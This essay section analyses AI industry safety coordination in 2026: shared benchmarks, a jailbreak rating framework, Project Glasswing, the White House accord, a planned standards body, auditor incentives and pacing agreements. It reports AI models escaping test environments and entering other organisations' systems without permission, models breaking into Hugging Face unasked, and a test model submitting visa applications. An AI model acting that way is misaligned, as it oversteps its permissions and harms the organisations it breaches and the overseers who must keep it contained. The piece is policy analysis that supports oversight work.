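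If the hypothesis holds for the largest models, it is a problem for every developer, because varied training is also how companies make an agent useful for many kinds of work. They would need to look for reward-seeking most carefully in their most broadly trained models. The finding would be hard to share for safety alone, because a company that understands which habits spread could also encourage the profitable ones and produce a more capable model.

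Developers can test such a theory on their expensive training runs, while outside organisations have less to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. Publishing a general theory also reveals much less about a company's methods than publishing its training records would, so joint papers are only modest evidence of cooperation between companies. A few employees can write one while their employers withhold the details that other researchers would need to check whether the theory describes a real product.

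### Shared measurement

Developers can't easily compare what they learn if each uses its own tests. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, tried to solve this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024. The first version covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half of its 24,000 prompts are available for practice, and the rest stay hidden so that companies can't train their models on them. MLCommons uses other models to check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

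A model earns the top grade, "excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The lower grades compare its rate of rule-breaking answers with that of a reference system. "Very good" means less than half the reference's rate, and "good" means between half and one and a half times that rate. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, models that fail on 1.1% and 2.9% both count as "good", although the second fails more than twice as often.

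Errors by the judges can hide even larger differences. Suppose they wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers and catch every bad one. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would appear to fail on about 1.1%, and one that fails on 0.5% would appear to fail on about 1.5%. The second model fails five times as often, but its measured failure rate would be only about a third higher. The judges may also suit one company's style of refusal better than another's, as OpenAI's grader did.

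AILuminate's prompts are single messages, whereas many attackers get past a model's safeguards gradually over a long conversation. A single reply also can't show whether an agent will delete a database on the twentieth step of a task. The benchmark counts bad answers but doesn't measure how much damage each would do. It can identify chatbots with plainly inadequate safeguards, but a high grade is weak evidence that a capable agent is safe.

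The Frontier Model Forum has started to address severity in one area, jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how to rate these jailbreaks by combining scores for how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A company that receives 50 reports could then start with the most severe.

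The method is at version 1.0, and the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in danger. Its members have an interest in a lenient scale, which would make their own failures look minor. Outside researchers should be able to check whether the scale is too lenient if the companies show them enough real jailbreaks.

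### Project Glasswing

A developer can share access to a model as well as information about it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* puts the number of organisations at roughly 50, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike, and Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own AI models.

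The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. In its first progress report, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and repairing flaws many times faster than before. These accounts of the partners' gains come from Anthropic, but the products are widely used, and customers can easily confirm an increase in fixes.

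Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, with much less impressive results. According to early figures in The Next Web, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws, including 1,094 of high or critical severity, but only 97 had been patched, about 6% of the confirmed total.

Maintainers have had time to repair more flaws since then, so that percentage is an incomplete measure of the project. Anthropic's public ledger of its findings is a poor guide to progress. The security firm VulnCheck, which calls AI tools such as Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, reviewed the ledger after five months and found many discrepancies in Anthropic's data. The published records still covered only a small fraction of the findings. Even if maintainers had repaired five times as many flaws as the early figures show, most of the confirmed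 flaws would still be unrepaired.

Flaws can be fixed only as fast as people can read the reports, confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described more than 21,000 possible flaws still waiting for assessment, and said that company security teams and open-source maintainers were struggling with the number of reports. A report that nobody acts on can do harm, because each additional person who knows about an unfixed flaw might leak it.

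Several developers now run programmes of this kind, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and maintainers may hear from two companies about the same flaw. If each company sent 1,000 reports and half of the flaws were the same, 500 of the 2,000 reports would be duplicates. The companies could merge their lists before contacting maintainers, which would reveal little about how their models work. They could also send a tested patch with each report, since Meserole notes that advanced agents can increasingly write and test patches as well as find flaws. Maintainers would still have to review the patches, so it would be reasonable to ask the developers that profit from these models to pay for some of that time.

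## Shared safety standards and who enforces them

Shared standards leave a developer less freedom than a rival's warning about a jailbreak, which it can ignore, because every participant accepts rules about how it tests and protects its own models. These rules can reassure a careful company that its rivals are testing properly too, but only if somebody checks and breaking the rules does a company more harm than good. Two American schemes took shape in the autumn of 2026. Six companies signed an accord at the White House, and three of them are also planning their own standards body.

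### How a standard works

Suppose developers agree that no model should give serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. Turning that aim into a working standard takes six steps, and each can fail.

Developers must first define the risk. A standard that defines "serious help" as a complete recipe will not cover a model that can diagnose a novice's failed experiment. If the definition includes any useful information about viruses, the standard will cover ordinary teaching, and companies will interpret it to suit themselves.

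To set a shared safety standard, developers need a test and a threshold, for example that a model must comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. A company that has seen the test can train its model to pass without making it much safer. Rivals who negotiate a threshold also have a reason to pick one that all their models already meet.

Showing that a model meets a failure limit takes a large test. Suppose the limit is 0.1% of dangerous requests and a model's true failure rate is 0.5%. The model will still handle 300 such requests without a failure 22% of the time. If the company runs five such tests and reports only the best, its chance of a clean result rises to 72%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 requests with no failures. A standard therefore has to specify the size of the test and require companies to disclose every run.

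Someone independent of the developer must check this evidence. An auditor who sees only the developer's summary can't tell whether it omits failed runs, and one who relies on the developer for their next contract may avoid asking.

Incident reports should reveal problems that the tests missed. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, so counting each report against the company would reward those that monitor less.

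The last step is to punish breaches. In the two-developer game with *g* at 20, a developer gains 10 by shortening its tests, whatever its rival does. To remove that gain, the penalty has to exceed 40 if inspectors catch one breach in four, or 12.5 if they catch four in five. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, with annualised revenue above $65 billion, takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the fine can deter it only through the publicity and legal trouble that come with it.

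Small weaknesses at each step compound. If each of the six steps has an independent 90% chance of working against a particular danger, all six will work only 53% of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recommends a similar sequence in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. The explanation gives outsiders an argument to challenge, which a test score alone would not. The principles are guidance, so they describe the evidence developers should produce but set no penalties.

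### The White House accord

According to Mascellino, the accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor makes its own assessment of the company's controls and safety claims. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three.

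The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Several had recently failed to prevent this. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

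| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

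These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything at all. But each company must hire its auditor a month before the deadline for having standards the auditor can apply. The standards are internal, so six auditors could apply six different sets of rules. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

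President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, though the government has some leverage over developers. Its AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". It discussed no new rules at its first meeting, so enforcing that warning depends on what else the government can withhold, such as contracts. The Pentagon's decision to move most of its AI work away from Anthropic shows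 that losing contracts can hurt a developer, but also that officials may withhold them in disputes unrelated to safety standards.

Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose membership only partly overlaps with the accord's signatories. Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord but were not Forum members in June. Microsoft and Amazon are members, but both attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

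### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a standards body with a larger role. Their talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He said its funding should "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

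The companies first wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

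They plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December. The Authority would support outside testing before release, decide how companies report incidents, work out how they should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors.

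| | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with wider membership undecided |
| Who sets the standards | Each company, with regular meetings to discuss common practice | The Authority |
| Auditors | Each company hires its own | The Authority certifies them |
| Incidents | The government is building a reporting system | The Authority writes reporting rules |
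| Penalties | None | Not yet set out |

The table has no entry for penalties, and that gap matters more than the launch date. An Authority that could only publish advice would be similar to the Frontier Model Forum, but with more staff. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the companies modelled the plan on the US brokerage industry's regulator, which can end a broker's career.

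Members of the working group also disagree about who should run tests. Some want the Authority to do it, because they doubt that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the resources to keep up. Others would leave testing to existing bodies. If the Authority ran its own tests, it would not have to rely on companies' evidence, but it would need deep access to the models of the same companies that fund it.

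The two schemes could still complement each other, because the accord creates demand for auditors and the Authority could tell those auditors what to check. On the current schedule, though, the companies will choose their auditors before the Authority certifies any.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence about outside audits. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

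Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Both groups of auditors came from the same profession, so the difference lay in their incentives.

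The accord leaves AI companies in the same position as the factories under the old system. The companies could change this cheaply if each paid into a common fund and the Authority assigned auditors, rotated them and had a second team repeat a sample of their tests. The Authority could also guarantee auditors the right to publish unfavourable findings, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought control over what outside evaluators publish.

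Two features of AI make the remedy harder to copy. Deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities is partly a matter of judgement, so two competent teams may disagree, whereas anyone with the right instrument can repeat a pollution reading. Qualified auditors are also scarce. 李 reports that the working group has considered Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, as a scientific adviser, though it may not have approached everyone on its list. If she took the post, the Authority would have to keep her out of decisions about certifying METR or its competitors, and similar conflicts will recur in an industry with so few experts.

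Better access would also help. An auditor who visits once a year can check whether a company followed its procedures, but can easily miss a fault that appears for a week during training. This is one reason some people want evaluators permanently inside the companies.

### Brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and may enforce them. It supervises more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It examines their records, fines them, and can suspend or bar individuals from the business.

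Calling this self-regulation is slightly misleading. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm can't escape a penalty by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with compulsory membership would face similar legal challenges if no public agency oversaw it.

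Even with these powers, FINRA misses a good deal. In 2009, a committee of its own board found that its examiners had failed to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud despite several credible warnings. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. This research was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. Neither the accord nor the published plans for the Authority would make AI companies' disciplinary records public.

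### Nuclear operators

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, observe people at work, and give the plant a grade. The institute shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with a large improvement in how companies ran their reactors. His title refers to the industry's main motive. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the government or the public to shut every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in the worst operator's behaviour. Chief executives had to hear their plants' grades in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account, so a bad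 grade could cost a company money.

Peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that management was to blame, and the top executives left. Rees thinks the institute's influence depended heavily on a regulator that could close a plant when persuasion failed. But both the institute and the commission missed the corrosion that had eaten most of the way through the lid of Ohio's Davis-Besse reactor by 2002.

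AI developers share some of this common fate, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all. But candour is harder for them than it was for the nuclear companies of the 1980s, which mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a plant manager in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would be examining a direct competitor's most valuable secrets, so an AI version of the institute would need inspectors who don't work for a rival.

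### Chemical makers

US chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under this programme, their trade association required every member to follow codes on pollution, accidents, transport and dealings with neighbours. In the first years, the association did not have outsiders inspect members and expelled none for failing to comply.

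King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed roughly 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Using a federal register of toxic releases, they weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. They could then see whether a company was cleaner than its peers and whether it was improving faster.

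Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to take part. The programme did not speed up its members' progress, and they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while doing little itself.

Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But dirtier plants usually have more easy improvements available, so the members' slow progress is harder to excuse. A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a method meant to correct for the choice to join and found that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

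The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimates that taking part cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms a company's own plant and workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside it. Shared codes may work reasonably well without sanctions when companies already want the result and need to learn how to achieve it. If so, voluntary AI standards would be more likely to prevent outages, deleted databases and stolen model weights than misuse.

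### What separated success from failure

| | FINRA | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in its first years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Regular examinations | Expert teams about every two years | No outside inspection |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and bans | Pressure from peers, insurance costs | No expulsions |
| Government backing | Compulsory membership, SEC review | A regulator that can close plants | No agency enforced the codes |
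| Main weakness | Missed frauds, rehired offenders | Secret grades | Members could do little and keep the reputation |

Comparing three industries can't prove which of these features matters most, since the two stronger schemes had all of them and the weak one had none. But it is clear enough how each feature helps. Inspection makes a breach more likely to be caught, sanctions give companies more to lose from one, and government backing stops a company from avoiding both by leaving the scheme.

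The accord includes a form of inspection but no sanctions. The Authority might include both, but it isn't obvious what a company would lose by being expelled. OpenAI, for example, could still sell its models the next day. Membership would have to provide something a company can't easily do without. Congress could make membership compulsory, as it did for brokers. Government departments could buy only from members in good standing, and insurers could charge other developers more. Rivals who agreed to cut off a non-member would risk an antitrust suit, so the pressure should come from customers, insurers or the state.

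### Whether standards protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. It is fair to ask who writes the rules under both schemes.

Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a White House state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports that Stan cites. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, also traces it to that dinner, a week before the signing. Zuckerberg had opposed a regulator, and the accord he helped write does not create one. This suggests that the more immediate danger with the accord is that it is too weak. A newcomer could satisfy most of it by appointing a small team, an auditor and a board committee.

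Even light rules have fixed costs, however. If audits, reports and board work cost $10 million a year, that is 0.015% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. A start-up might respond by selling itself to a larger company, and the standard would then have unintentionally increased concentration.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only to those that, together with affiliated companies, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A smaller developer above the computing threshold still has to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. A university, or a company that adapts someone else's model for a specialized use such as dentistry, usually has no duties under the law.

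These exemptions address much of the objection about cost, but they create gaps. A company with little revenue can still build something dangerous. Computing thresholds also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside the law. A threshold based on tested capability would avoid this, but developers would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether the rules applied to them. Cheap public tests run by a government institute would solve most of that problem.

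The Authority is likely to start with its founders. 李 reports that its planners don't expect Meta or most open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, though any whose models reach the threshold could come under the standards later. This protects them from early costs but also excludes them while the founders write the rules. For example, the Authority could require developers to be able to withdraw a model within a day of discovering a dangerous flaw. OpenAI could comply easily, but an open-weight developer never could, however careful its tests, because it can't recall downloaded copies. The rule might be justified for the most dangerous models, but three companies that sell access to closed models shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

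Some safeguards would make capture less likely. The Authority could publish drafts and the reasons for each rule, give independent experts a majority on its board, and let smaller and open-weight developers vote on standards that may later bind them. It could also require a result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and let each company choose how to reach it, because a rule that prescribes a particular safety technique favors companies that already use it.

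### Voluntary and binding rules

Voluntary standards can start sooner and change faster than laws. The six companies signed the accord about a week after Zuckerberg first raised it, whereas a law can take years. Developers also know far more than legislators about how their models fail, and a test that was demanding in January may be useless by June. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls self-regulation of frontier AI "in many ways a positive step" for similar reasons, but notes that other questions remain open.

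The first argument for binding rules is that some companies won't volunteer. A promise among six leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer. Companies that do sign can also change their minds, as did the four that weakened or dropped their promises to pause. In a statement published in May in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". The record on Responsible Care supports him where outsiders bear the harm, but it gives less reason to doubt that companies are willing to prevent accidents that would ruin them.

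US policy has so far been voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 created a system for reviewing frontier models before release, but developers can decline to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Signatories of the accord left open the possibility of legal requirements, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

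At least one leading developer has asked for legislation. In June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company may prefer this for reasons other than safety, because one federal rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. The federal law could be stricter or looser than the laws it replaced, depending on whether states could still set stricter rules.

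Three proposals before Congress would go well beyond the accord. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer must do before that point:

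| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model harms third parties in ways its developer didn't intend |

Requiring approval before release would give a regulator the most power over a developer, because the company loses sales every day it waits. It would also do the most damage if the regulator were slow. The best open-weight models need about three months to catch up with the leading models. If approval took that long and applied only to American companies, customers could have a foreign model of similar ability, with no comparable review, by the time the American one was released. The regulator would need enough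 qualified staff to finish most reviews in weeks, and it would have to compete for them with the industry it regulates.

Liability lets a company release a model without waiting for approval and pay if the model does harm. It becomes less effective when the damage would exceed what the company owns. Approval therefore makes most sense for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, and liability for the much larger number of ordinary failures.

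Rules can also be partly binding. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but allows the state to fine a company that doesn't follow it. This uses the company's technical knowledge and makes its promises harder to drop without notice. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. A legal minimum would limit that, for instance by requiring every framework to cover biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and to state numerical thresholds.

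The strongest candidates for binding rules are the duties that companies have the most to gain by evading: reporting incidents, giving auditors access, letting auditors publish, and paying a penalty for false statements. Legislators can write these duties into law without knowing which test will be best next year. A technical body that can revise tests and thresholds quickly is better placed to choose them, provided that a public agency can reject a weak standard, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules.

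Several international and national bodies could supply such standards, and developers could adopt them before Congress acts. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the accord's main outside check will be the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by 31 December, and their effectiveness will depend heavily on what the companies let them see and publish.

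## Agreements to slow development and how to check them

A pacing agreement limits how soon a developer may build a better model, unlike a safety standard, which specifies how to test models. Between June and November 2026, the idea went from one company's research paper to an outline for a federal law. So far, the only limits in force are those that individual companies have set for themselves.

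### The parts of a pacing agreement

Pacing AI development is milder than pausing it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, in which pausing is stepping on the brakes and pacing is not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. An agreement to pace development must specify what it limits, what triggers the limit, who must join, how members check on one another, and when a member may leave.

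*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three kinds of limit on AI development. Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI, chiefly computing power. Safety gates stop a developer from going further until it meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence.

Computing power is easy to count, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game a limit on it. Suppose a company may use 40% of its computing power for capability research. If it files a quarter of its capability research under safety or customer service, it can use 53% and still report 40%. A safety gate needs tests with clear results, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its tests didn't produce them. A speed limit needs a unit of progress, which is hard to define when models rank differently on different tests.

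An agreement to slow development could take effect on a set date, at a capability threshold or after an accident. An accident is the easiest of these to recognise, but by then some harm has occurred. A limit that always applies needs no trigger, though it costs members money even when the danger is low.

In June 2026, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic loosely modelled this idea on the arms control treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine.

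Members also need to be able to leave the agreement, since few companies would sign if an outsider could overtake them while they were bound by it. But a company that can leave at any moment could secretly prepare to speed up and gain an advantage over the other members. Requiring 90 days' notice would reduce that advantage, because the others could use the time to prepare too.

### The July 2026 statement

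In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, but nobody had asked the models to attack that target. On 28 July, employees of competing developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter, which warns that developers may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The letter says society might need to buy time, but each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

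The signatories' account of the problem resembles the two-developer game, and it is useful evidence because it comes from people taking part in the race. The first 1,224 included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

Support varied by company. In an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of employees had signed the statement at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Employees who didn't sign may still agree with the statement, since some may never have seen it.

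Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement played down the danger. Mowshowitz defended its careful wording, arguing that people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare.

### Amodei's September proposal

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested what badly aligned agents might do once they became more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

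He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives an outside team lasting, employee-like access.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

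Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to improve alignment.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The commentator Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement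 on safety* (2026), Altman added that companies didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

The companies agreed on an aim, but none of their replies committed a company to a particular pace of development. Admitting evaluators requires them to give up much less than slowing down would.

### What the companies have done since

Both leading developers have paused some of their work:

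| Developer | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, after incidents it disclosed in July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some of it still paused on 1 September |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
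| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the earlier pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it tests models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only after meeting set security goals. In November, it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, including some of the senior leaders who build its models. Moving researchers also limits an input to development, and it may slow a company more than a short delay in training.

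Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay in pretraining (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In commercial terms that is fair, because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

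But the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when training starts, so the delay holds back the product more than the research behind it.

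Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to be ruinous, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they might react differently to a delay with no end date.

### The five elements of a law

In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

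- Risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents.
- Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for the government to block a release or internal training.
- Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.
- A waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve later ones.
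- A block on training or deploying models that reach set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period, which targets recursive self-improvement, is the most specific of these. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen it. Anthropic is trying 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of the pressure the company faces from investors and rivals. Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, so it can end them when it likes.

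A fixed wait slows development more as research gets faster. If building each new model takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to the time. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait adds up to 47%. The actual slowdown may be smaller because the company can keep using its previous model during the wait.

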